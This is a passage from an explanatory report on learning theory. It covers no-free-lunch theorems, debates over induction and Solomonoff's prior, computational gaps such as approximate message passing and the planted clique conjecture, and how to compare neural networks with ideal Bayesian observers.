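In most of the problems so far, the lowest achievable error falls as data accumulate because each observation carries some information about the others. But if every pattern of outcomes is equally likely, the observed cases carry no information about the rest, so no amount of data lowers the error on new cases. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first ones about learning in the 1990s.

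### Three days of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who eats oatmeal every morning and predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the record of previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A learner needs a prediction for each of the seven possible records of previous days (none, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible learners. The table shows the number of wrong predictions for three learners that all predict T on the first day.

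| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each learner is always right in one history, wrong a third of the time in three, wrong two thirds of the time in three, and always wrong in one. The same is true of the other 125 learners. Anyone who knows a learner's rule and which of its predictions were right can work out the history day by day, so each of the eight histories produces a different one of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong predictions.

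If the histories are equally likely, the Bayes risk is an error rate of 1/2, and every learner attains it. They all do equally well because predictions are scored only as right or wrong. If the learner instead states a probability and the loss is squared error, always stating 1/2 has a loss of 1/4, while always stating 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. Even then, the record of past days does not help the learner predict.

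Unlike a uniform prior over a coin's bias, a uniform prior over histories prevents any learning from past days. Under the uniform prior over bias, three days of tasty oatmeal (TTT) have probability 1/4, and after two tasty days the third is tasty with probability 3/4. When all histories are equally likely, TTT has probability 1/8, and the third day is tasty with probability 1/2 whatever happened before. This prior is equivalent to certainty that each day is an independent toss of a fair coin. George Boole made the same point in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag. If each ball is independently as likely to be black as white, past draws give no information about the balls not yet drawn.

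### Seen and unseen cases

Now suppose the learner can check whether each bowl is hot, bright and smelly before tasting it. There are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. After the learner has tasted six kinds, four labelings remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts for the other two kinds, both predictions are right under one of these labelings, exactly one prediction is right under two of them, and neither is right under the fourth.

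The general proof is by counting. Suppose there are n cases and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m cases. Then k^(n − m) labelings fit the data. For any unseen case, each of the k labels occurs in exactly k^(n − m − 1) of them. Any guess is therefore right in 1/k of these labelings, so under the uniform prior every learner's expected error on unseen cases is 1 − 1/k.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and each possible value at 0 occurs in about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess that the function turns 0 into 0, but one function that fits adds (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to x and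 takes the remainder after division by 19, and it turns 0 into 9.

Wolpert's version allows for noise. Each kind of bowl has its own probability of being tasty, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, like a separate coin from the uniform machine. A learner who tastes some kinds therefore learns nothing about the others. The next bowl of an unseen kind is tasty with probability 1/2, so either prediction is wrong half the time. The average error rate over datasets and unseen kinds is also 1/2.

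A learner can still learn about the kinds of bowl it has seen. After one tasty bowl of a given kind, the next of that kind is tasty with probability 2/3. Wolpert therefore counts errors only on unseen cases, whereas most learning theory counts errors on all cases, seen and unseen. The choice hardly matters when there are many more possible cases than examples. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than one in a million.

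### From the average to the worst case

Learning theorists use the same uniform prior to prove a worst-case bound. Suppose there are 2m equally likely points and the learner sees the labels of m randomly drawn examples, so at least half the points are unseen. If all labelings are equally likely, the learner is wrong on half the unseen points on average, and its expected error over all points is at least 1/4. For every learner, some labeling therefore makes the expected error at least 1/4.

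A learner that always outputs that same labeling makes no errors on it, so the problem is solvable. With k labels, the same steps give a bound of (1 − 1/k)/2. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) uses a theorem of this kind to prove that certain limitations of language models hold for every training algorithm.

The bound also shows how many examples a learner needs when it knows the true rule belongs to a certain set. If the set has VC dimension d, its rules can label some d points in every possible way. When only those points can occur, the argument above applies, so with d/2 examples or fewer, every learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 under some rule in the set.

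To get a bound for a smaller error ε, we make most of the points rare. Give one point probability 1 − 4ε and divide the remaining 4ε equally among the other d − 1. After n examples, each rare point is still unseen with probability at least 1 − 4εn/(d − 1). This is at least 1/2 as long as

n ≤ (d − 1)/(8ε).

The unseen points then have a total probability of at least 2ε on average. When labels are random, the learner mislabels half of that probability on average, so its expected error is at least ε for some rule in the set.

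When d is greater than 1, the bound implies a worst-case expected error of at least (d − 1)/(8n) after n examples, which is of the same order as Xu and Raginsky's upper bound for large samples. Guaranteeing an expected error below 1 percent therefore takes more than 25 examples for rules that divide a plane with a straight line, where d is 3, and more than 1,250 for rules that compare a weighted sum of 100 inputs with a cutoff, where d is 101. If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough. The bound is useless for the machine that rejects long parts, because d is 1.

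### Are all learning algorithms equivalent?

Every rule for turning data into predictions therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Most researchers accept this but disagree about whether it leaves any reason to prefer one learning algorithm to another.

Wolpert originally concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". His best-known example is cross-validation. In the simplest version, a scientist trains several candidate algorithms on half the data and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. A second scientist uses anti-cross-validation, keeping the one with the most errors. Each procedure is a rule for turning data into predictions, so under a uniform prior both have the same expected error on unseen cases.

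Critics reply that the uniform prior assumes the conclusion. Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under a uniform prior, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues wrote in 1995 that this prior defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible". All methods do equally badly in such a universe, but that is no reason to think they do equally well in ours.

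Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses a uniform prior as a tool for comparing algorithms and denies that the theorems recommend it. He argues that anyone who prefers cross-validation to anti-cross-validation must be relying on some other prior. He grants that practically every scientist has this preference, and that cases where anti-cross-validation wins are hard to construct. But nobody has written down the prior that would justify the preference.

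Some non-uniform priors are just as unhelpful, so saying that the real world isn't uniform doesn't meet this challenge. If the last two kinds of bowl always have the same label as each other but the labels are otherwise random, someone who has tasted the other six kinds still has an expected error of 1/2. Wolpert adds that every algorithm again does equally well when averaged over all possible priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the assumption of uniformity from labelings to priors, since a uniform average over priors gives every labeling the same probability. In their view, the burden is on Wolpert to justify the uniform weighting, and it isn't clear what a probability distribution over all learning problems would describe.

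They defend a weaker claim, that for every learner there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This claim needs no prior, and it allows some learners to be better than others. Gordon Belot proved that, for certain kinds of learner that predict endless sequences, each learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in further cases too, so none of them is best.

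### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that the theorems overlook the way many standard methods work. The theorems treat an algorithm as a function of the data alone, but these methods also need a model, which the user chooses to suit the problem. A Bayesian method, for example, needs a prior before it can give an answer. The question is then whether the method makes good use of whatever model it is given.

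For some methods we can prove that it does. Suppose the model is a finite set F of classifiers, and the method picks the one with the fewest errors on n independent examples. Its expected error is then at most

the lowest error in F + √( log|F| / (2n) ),

where |F| is the number of classifiers in F. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the second term is 1.9 percentage points. A perverse method that picks the classifier with the most errors ends up, on average, within 1.9 points of the worst in F. If the best classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time and the worst 60 percent, the first method has an expected error of at most 11.9 percent and the second at least 58.1 percent.

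These guarantees hold for every distribution of the data, so they also hold under Wolpert's uniform prior, where the two methods are supposed to do equally well. The two results are consistent because, under that prior, the best and worst classifiers in F can both be expected to have error rates close to 50 percent, so even a classifier close to the best is expected to do only about as well as guessing.

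Wolpert objects that such guarantees hold the truth fixed and average over datasets, whereas a scientist knows the dataset and not the truth. Without a prior, we can't turn such a guarantee into one that holds given the dataset. This is an old dispute between Bayesians and frequentists, and the theorems don't settle it. But if someone has reason to think that F contains a good classifier, the guarantee gives them a reason to prefer the first method. The remaining difficulty is where they could get a reason to think that about F.

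### Hume's problem

David Hume raised this difficulty in 1748. We expect the future to resemble the past, but he wrote that "the consequence seems nowise necessary" (quoted in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, 2026). Hume argued that logic alone can't show that such inferences will succeed, because their failure involves no contradiction. Experience can't show it either, because reasoning from past success to future success is itself an inference of this kind.

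Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learner fails in some possible situation, to the first part of Hume's argument about induction. The usual Bayesian answer to Hume is that evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis by Bayes' rule, but whether it does depends on the prior. After two tasty days, the probability of a third is 3/4 under a uniform prior over the chance of a tasty day and 1/2 under a uniform prior over all sequences of tasty and non-tasty days.

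Some philosophers reject Hume's premise that all induction rests on a single principle, the uniformity of nature. Elliott Sober argues that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. For example, a breeder relies on Mendel's laws, and a surveyor relies on the accuracy of an instrument. Sober's view is closer to how people justify their inferences, and it fits the idea of choosing a model for each problem. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that each local assumption needs its own justification, which leads to a regress.

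Ebtekar and colleagues prove what they call a "meta" no-free-lunch theorem, a counterpart to the second part of Hume's argument. When every possibility is equally likely, our record on earlier problems cannot teach us which prior to use. Suppose someone has spent three days at each of fifty hotels, and at each one the oatmeal was the same every day. Each hotel's history can be treated as a single label with eight possible values, so the earlier counting argument applies to hotels instead of days. All eight histories at the fifty-first hotel fit the record, and each occurs in equally many of the remaining possibilities, so the record helps only someone who already expected hotels to resemble one another.

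The same applies to evolution. Suppose each creature in an enormous population is born with a function that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and every possible function is equally common. Each day a number comes up, and only the creatures whose function maps it to itself survive. After three days, every survivor gets those three numbers right, but only 1 in 19 survives a new number on the fourth day, the same as by chance. Natural selection can produce creatures that do better than chance on new numbers only if some functions are more common than others in the initial population.

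### Following the best forecaster

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes a response to Hume's problem of induction that makes no prediction about the world. Even if we can't show that induction will succeed, we might show that it does about as well as any method available to us. Hans Reichenbach tried something similar earlier in the twentieth century. Schurz's scheme, called meta-induction, applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. We record how well each available method has predicted and give more weight to the successful ones.

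Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a guarantee of this kind for log loss. Suppose forecaster i gives the whole sequence x probability Qᵢ(x), and we combine the forecasters with initial weights wᵢ, updating the weights by Bayes' rule. Our probability for x is the weighted sum of theirs, so it is at least wᵢQᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

our total loss − forecaster i's total loss ≤ log(1/wᵢ).

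If we give ten forecasters equal weights, our total loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most 3.3 bits, or 0.0033 bits a day over a thousand days. The similar limit earlier in this report was on the expected loss of a learner who gave the true θ a small prior probability. This limit holds for every sequence, even if none of the forecasters is right.

The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it is only relative. If all histories are equally likely, no forecaster can expect to beat someone who says 1/2 every day, so none is worth following. Schurz says of people who assume such a prior that "they are a priori certain that the world is irregular". The "meta" theorem doesn't refute him either. The forecaster with the best record may start to fail tomorrow, but we will still finish within 3.3 bits of whichever one turns out best overall. We can't use the guarantee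 to choose which forecasters to include.

### A prior over programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that in effect includes every computer program. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that a computer's output begins with that sequence when the computer runs random bits as a program. A given ℓ-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so sequences that a short program can produce get high probability. A million ones in a row need only a short program, but a record of a million coin tosses usually needs one about a million bits long.

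The same inequality as before implies that a forecaster whose program is 1,000 bits long can beat Solomonoff's predictor by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that Solomonoff's prior is consistent with both Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

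Lattimore and Hutter use this prior to answer Wolpert. They prove that if the labels are drawn from this prior and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of a very large set of cases, some algorithm does better than chance. Suppose every label so far is 1. The labeling that gives 1 to every case has a prior probability that stays above a fixed level as the number of cases grows, while the probability of any labeling with exceptions among the last few cases shrinks to zero. They call their theorem "extremely weak" because the advantage over chance may be tiny.

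Their stronger result bounds the error rate of a method that picks the simplest labeling consistent with the examples. On the remaining cases, that rate is at most roughly twice the complexity of the true labeling, in bits, divided by the number of examples. If the complexity is 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples are chosen at random from 10 million cases, the bound is about 2 percent, ignoring constants of a few hundred bits.

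The examples have to be well chosen. Suppose the cases are the sixteen four-bit strings, each labeled with its first bit, and the learner sees only the eight that begin with 0. The simplest rule consistent with them labels every string 0, which is wrong for the other eight.

Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have merely assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with his theorems. They agree that this prior is a bias but call it universal, because it favors no type of structure over another.

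### Short in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the shortest description of the oatmeal might be "tasty until day 1,000, then never again". Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, so the choice of language matters less as a sequence grows. But for any given sequence, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing different languages. Ebtekar and colleagues add that every prior favors simplicity in some language, since we can design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable.

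Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictor succeeds. Mixing all the candidate predictors with any computable positive weights gives a predictor of the same class as Solomonoff's, and the proof of its success requires only that each candidate has some positive weight.

Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable, because no program can determine which other programs will ever produce output. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable rule can replace it. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which it gives probability 1/2 or less. A program can generate this sequence, so another predictor could get every outcome right, but the first one loses at least one bit each time. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor don't always converge,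 so using one means giving up the claim to universality.

### Competing with accessible methods

Ebtekar and colleagues try to answer the language objection by changing what counts as simple. They give Solomonoff's computer access to all the information the learner already has, such as books, software and past data. A method is accessible if a short program can produce it using this information. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. The learner's information also includes any programming language they have, so the choice of the original language matters much less.

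Let M be the predictor with access to this store, and let p be any rival's program. Up to a constant that depends only on the original computer,

M's total log loss exceeds the rival's by at most the information that p contains about the data beyond what is in the store.

The right side is the amount by which M's loss would fall if M could also read p. The inequality holds because a predictor that can read both the store and p does at least as well as the rival, apart from the constant. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a program generated from r bits of new code, the store and random numbers contains, on average, at most about r bits of this information. A program containing next year's football results would easily beat M, but nobody can write one now.

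This makes the dependence on language less arbitrary, because the prior now reflects what a particular learner has access to. Learners with different libraries still have different priors. The argument also assumes that people who design predictors are computable processes, so they can't obtain information in some other way.

As in Schurz's proposal, the guarantee is relative. If the oatmeal is a series of fair coin tosses, M will lose about one bit a day, and so will every other method. The theorem gives a reason to keep using a method that learns from experience, since no accessible alternative would do much better. It doesn't give what Hume wanted, which was a reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

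That reason applies only to log loss. If the learner has to commit to a definite prediction at each step, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M is always wrong. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, and both rules are about as accessible as a rule can be. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires M's uncomputable predictions. They suggest that a guarantee for other losses may be possible if it allows for this kind of information, but they haven't proved one.

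## Can actual learners reach the floor?

The proof that no procedure can beat the posterior's average error allows the learner unlimited computing time. For a coin this hardly matters, since the posterior mean has a simple formula. In other problems the best guess could take longer than the age of the universe to compute, and the fast methods people use instead may need several times as much data to reach the same average error.

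### Why the exact posterior can be out of reach

In the regression problem, 10 of 10,000 variables are active, and each outcome is the sum of the active variables plus noise. The obvious way to find the posterior probability that a particular variable is active is to measure how well every set of ten variables fits the data, then add up the probabilities of the sets that contain that variable. A computer that checked a billion sets per second would take about 9 × 10¹⁶ years to check all 2.7 × 10³³ of them.

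A cleverer algorithm might get the same answer without visiting every set. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. To argue that a problem has no efficient algorithm, they often prove that it is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for every case of it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

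A proof that a problem is NP-hard has limited relevance here, because it concerns the hardest datasets, while the Bayes risk is an average over datasets drawn under the prior. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) studies how to sort n points into K groups. Exact K-means, which picks the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from the points to their group centers, works with as little data as possible but is NP-hard. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, then every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets, but those datasets may almost never occur under the prior. Carpentier and Verzelen therefore regard worst-case hardness results as uninformative for this problem.

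### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) is one of the best fast methods for sparse regression. It starts by giving every variable its prior probability of being active, here 0.001, and then repeats three steps.

1. Subtract from each outcome the value that the current probabilities predict.
2. For each variable, multiply what is left of each outcome by the variable's value, average over the observations, and add the variable's current probability. The result is a noisy reading of 1 if the variable is active and of 0 if it isn't.
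3. Apply Bayes' rule to each reading separately to get a new probability.

The first step also includes a small correction for using the same data in every round. This correction makes the errors in the readings behave like normal noise. A round takes a few million multiplications in this example, so a laptop can run hundreds of rounds in seconds.

We can work out when AMP succeeds from the size of the noise in step 2. If D is the current total squared error over all variables and σ² is the noise variance, what remains of each outcome has variance D + σ², and averaging over n observations leaves a noise variance of (D + σ²)/n. At the start, D is about k, the number of active variables. The active ones then look like k signals of height 1 among p noisy readings. As in Takeuchi's problem, they stand out only if that height is above √(2 log(p/k)) standard errors, which requires

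n > 2(k + σ²) log(p/k).

Above this threshold, AMP finds some active variables in the first rounds. This lowers D, which makes the readings less noisy, and later rounds find the remaining variables. Below the threshold, the probabilities barely move from 0.001 however many rounds AMP runs.

Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2020) prove in *All-or-Nothing Phenomena* that AMP's error drops at this point. The optimal learner needs only n* = 2k log(p/k)/log(1 + k/σ²) observations, the all-or-nothing threshold described earlier. With noise variance 1, n* is 58 and AMP's threshold is 152.

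| Noise variance σ² | Optimal learner's threshold | AMP's threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 199 | 276 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 58 | 152 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 140 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 138 | 6.9 |

Reducing the measurement noise σ² helps the optimal learner much more than it helps AMP, because most of the noise in AMP's first readings comes from the nine other active variables it hasn't found yet. The optimal learner tests whole sets, and the correct set leaves only σ² unexplained. Reeves and colleagues note in their earlier paper that without measurement noise, a single observation identifies the set, because no two sets of variables have exactly the same sum.

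The table applies limiting formulas to a finite problem. The proof for AMP first lets the number of variables grow with a fixed fraction of them active, then lets that fraction shrink to zero. With 10,000 variables, the changes at both thresholds would be more gradual than the formulas predict.

The same threshold applies to other standard methods, such as the LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the estimated effects, and orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one variable at a time. Physicists had predicted many such gaps with methods that *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps* (Bandeira and Perry, 2018) calls largely non-rigorous but extremely precise.

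According to *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm* (2017), AMP can succeed between the two thresholds if the effects follow a known ordering, or if the variables' values have a special pattern called spatial coupling. An engineer can build either into a communication code, but a researcher working with ordinary data can't arrange for them.

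The same paper discusses the overlap gap property as a possible reason for the difficulty in the general case. Sets of variables that fit the data almost as well as possible share either most of their members or few, with nothing in between. A search that improves its answer by swapping one variable at a time would have to pass through sets that fit badly. This explains why such searches get stuck, but it doesn't show that other kinds of algorithm would.

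In some problems the gap has no upper limit. Barbier, Macris and Rush (2020), in *All-or-nothing statistical and computational phase transitions in sparse spiked matrix estimation*, study how to recover a hidden list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from noisy products of every pair. As the nonzero fraction shrinks, the ratio of the signal AMP needs to the signal the optimal learner needs grows without bound.

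### The hidden clique

AMP's failure doesn't show that every fast algorithm fails. Nobody can currently prove that, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem with easily checked solutions has an efficient algorithm, so finding the best-fitting set would be easy and the gap would disappear. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026. The case for computational gaps therefore rests on assumptions and on the failure of particular kinds of algorithm.

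The most common assumption concerns the planted clique problem. Suppose any two people in a network of n are friends with probability 1/2. Someone then picks k people at random and makes them all friends with one another, and the task is to find them. Chance alone would produce a largest group of mutual friends with about 2 log₂ n members, so a larger planted group is recognizable in principle. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls this size the statistical threshold and says the only known way to reach it is to search through groups of about log n people, which takes time n^(O(log n)).

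For a million people, the statistical threshold is a clique of about 40, but fast algorithms need far larger cliques. An ordinary person in this network has 500,000 friends, give or take 500. Belonging to a clique of 40 adds about 20 friends, too few to stand out from that variation. In a network of n people, the variation is √n/2 and belonging to a clique of k people adds about k/2 friends, so k has to be comparable to √n before individual members are at all unusual. A message-passing algorithm by Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari finds cliques of 0.61√n, or 607 people in this network, in time roughly proportional to the number of pairs of people.

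We can find somewhat smaller cliques by spending more time. We guess one member and keep only that person's friends. If the guess is right, half of the outsiders disappear and the whole clique remains, so the clique is √2 times larger relative to the square root of the network's size. About √n random guesses are enough to find a member. Halving the detectable size this way multiplies the work by n, here a million.

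*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reduces the running time for cliques of size √n/3 from n³ to about n^2.37. The algorithm relies on fast matrix multiplication, so the better multiplication method that OpenAI found in October 2026 lowers the exponent to 2.25. But all these methods need the clique size k to be at least some fixed fraction of √n. Kunisky and Mao report that decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques that grow more slowly than √n.

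The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reach the floor for finding a clique hidden in a random graph. Researchers have shown that if it holds, efficient algorithms also fall short of the floor in several other problems, including versions of clustering and of sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a pattern involving only a few of many variables. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) proves that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent, whether they require the algorithm to succeed almost always or only occasionally. A result can therefore assume any of these versions, but results that assume different ones don't support one another independently.

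### What the failure of whole classes of algorithms shows

Further evidence for the conjecture comes from proofs that several broad classes of algorithm fail on small cliques. Kunisky and Mao's list of these classes includes certain random searches, algorithms that use the data only through averages, and a powerful family of optimization methods called sum-of-squares. The sum-of-squares result doesn't quite cover every clique size below √n.

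Another class is low-degree polynomials, which are sums of products of a few data points each. For example, the number of triangles in a network is a polynomial of degree 3. In many problems, polynomials of degree about log n do as well as the best known efficient algorithms. Samuel Hopkins conjectured more generally that if polynomials of slightly higher degree can't tell a network with a hidden pattern from a purely random one, no efficient algorithm can, provided that the pattern doesn't depend on how we label the people and that some noise is present.

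*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) gives a counterexample. Each person has a hidden string of bits, and a rule in arithmetic modulo 2 determines from any two people's strings whether they are linked. Any collection of up to roughly (log n)² possible links looks exactly like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect the pattern. But a test that multiplies entries of the network together and checks the resulting columns for linear dependence can detect it, in time proportional to the number of pairs. The test still works if someone replaces a small fixed fraction of the links with coin tosses. Mao concludes that a correct version of the conjecture needs a further condition.

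Planted cliques and sparse regression have no known algebraic structure of this type, so the counterexample doesn't give a faster algorithm for either. Carpentier and Verzelen still consider the failure of low-degree polynomials one of the strongest available arguments for a gap. That seems reasonable if we treat the failure as a prediction about a particular problem, not a theorem about all algorithms.

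Their own result shows how large the predicted gaps can be. They construct a clustering problem with d yes-or-no features and about d² groups, in which averages of products of up to five features contain no information about the groups. If the groups are only moderately far apart, a learner with unlimited computation can cluster the points with roughly d³ of them, but low-degree polynomials need at least about d^5.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a thousand features, that is about 30 million times as much data. The known efficient algorithms need even more, so the true computational threshold could be well above this bound.

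### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some older hardness claims no longer have any support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables and three terms per clause can be true, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis.

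Computational Complexity lists results whose proofs relied on a false assumption. One of them, which may still be true, is that nobody can find a clique of size k in an arbitrary network much faster than by trying all groups of k people.

The planted clique conjecture doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm doesn't weaken it. That algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), while exhaustive search already finds a planted clique in the much shorter time n^(O(log n)). The proofs that particular classes of algorithm fail are also unaffected, because they don't rely on any assumption about 3-SAT. K-means is still NP-hard, although this is evidence of difficulty only if P ≠ NP.

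Still, the episode should lower our confidence in arguments from failed attempts. Two other widely believed conjectures about running times, on finding three numbers that add up to zero and on shortest paths in networks, were disproved the same month. As Gasarch points out, the number of people who have worked on a problem isn't mathematical evidence. The planted clique conjecture has more support than that. But even in the best-studied cases, we know only that the algorithms people have analyzed don't reach the floor, and it remains a conjecture that no efficient learner can.

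### Learners that have to learn the prior

A trained neural network faces a second obstacle because it is not given the prior. It must learn which values of θ are common from many training sequences, each with its own θ. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for transformers, the networks behind language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input. Xie and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed that the model is in effect applying Bayes' rule to a prior it learned in training.

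Jeon and colleagues divide the best possible log loss into three parts: the loss from randomness that nobody can predict, the loss from having to learn what the sequences have in common, and the loss from having to learn each sequence's own θ. Suppose each sequence has ten readings with noise variance 1, its mean θ varies with variance 1 around a population mean, and the population mean has a standard normal prior. Learning each θ adds 0.12 nats per reading, no matter how many sequences there are. Learning the population mean adds another 0.012 nats per reading over ten sequences, but only 0.0003 over a thousand. More training sequences therefore reduce the loss from not knowing the prior over θ, but they don't lower the floor for a learner who already knows it.

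They also bound the learning error when a transformer with random weights generates the data. For a small transformer with two layers, a vocabulary of 100, an attention dimension of 100 and a context of 100 words, the bound is 0.017 nats per word after 100 million words. But this bound applies to the exact posterior over about 40,000 weights. A network trained by gradually adjusting its weights may do worse, and the theorem doesn't bound how much worse.

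When the prior is known, an experimenter can measure the shortfall directly. After seven heads in ten flips of a coin from the uniform machine, for example, a network that forecasts 0.70 instead of the correct 2/3 has an extra log loss of 0.0026 nats on average.

### Telling the causes of a shortfall apart

Psychologists use the same comparison for people, and call the rule that reaches the floor an ideal observer. A person or network whose average error is above the floor may be ignoring some of the data, or may have learned the wrong prior. The average error alone can't distinguish these two causes. Four imaginary learners who estimate the bias of coins from the uniform machine illustrate the problem.

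| Learner | Average squared error, 10 flips | Average squared error, 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.0139 | 0.0016 |
| Uses only half the flips | 0.0238 | 0.0032 |
| Trained only on coins with θ = 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.0238 | 0.0210 |
| Draws one guess at random from the posterior | 0.0278 | 0.0033 |

With ten flips, the forgetful learner and the narrowly trained learner have nearly the same error, but their guesses differ. After six heads, the ideal observer guesses 0.58. The forgetful learner guesses 0.57 on average, and the narrowly trained learner guesses 0.70 because it treats six heads as strong evidence for a coin with θ = 3/4. With a hundred flips, the forgetful learner's error falls to twice the floor, while the narrowly trained learner's error hardly improves.

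The narrowly trained learner may have learned its training set perfectly. On coins with θ = 1/4 or 3/4, its average error after ten flips is 0.0082, which is the floor for that prior. Anyone who tested it only on these coins would conclude that it was an ideal observer.

The learner that draws its guess at random from the posterior has the right prior and uses all the flips. With a hundred flips, its error is almost the same as the forgetful learner's, but you can identify it by showing it the same sequence twice, since its two guesses will usually differ. Drawing a single guess can be a sensible shortcut when averaging over the whole posterior would take too long.

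For a coin, the ideal observer's rule is easy to compute, so if a learner's error is far above the floor, the fault lies with the learner. In sparse regression the ideal rule may be hard to compute, so a network should be compared with the best known fast algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP), as well as with the floor. Suppose a network looks for the 10 active variables among 10,000, with noise variance 1, and its total error stays near 9.99, the error expected with no data. At 100 observations, AMP would do about as badly according to the limiting formulas, so we can infer little about the network's training or learned prior from its failure. At 300 observations, AMP should find nearly all the active variables, and a network that still finds none could do better by using the same data more efficiently.
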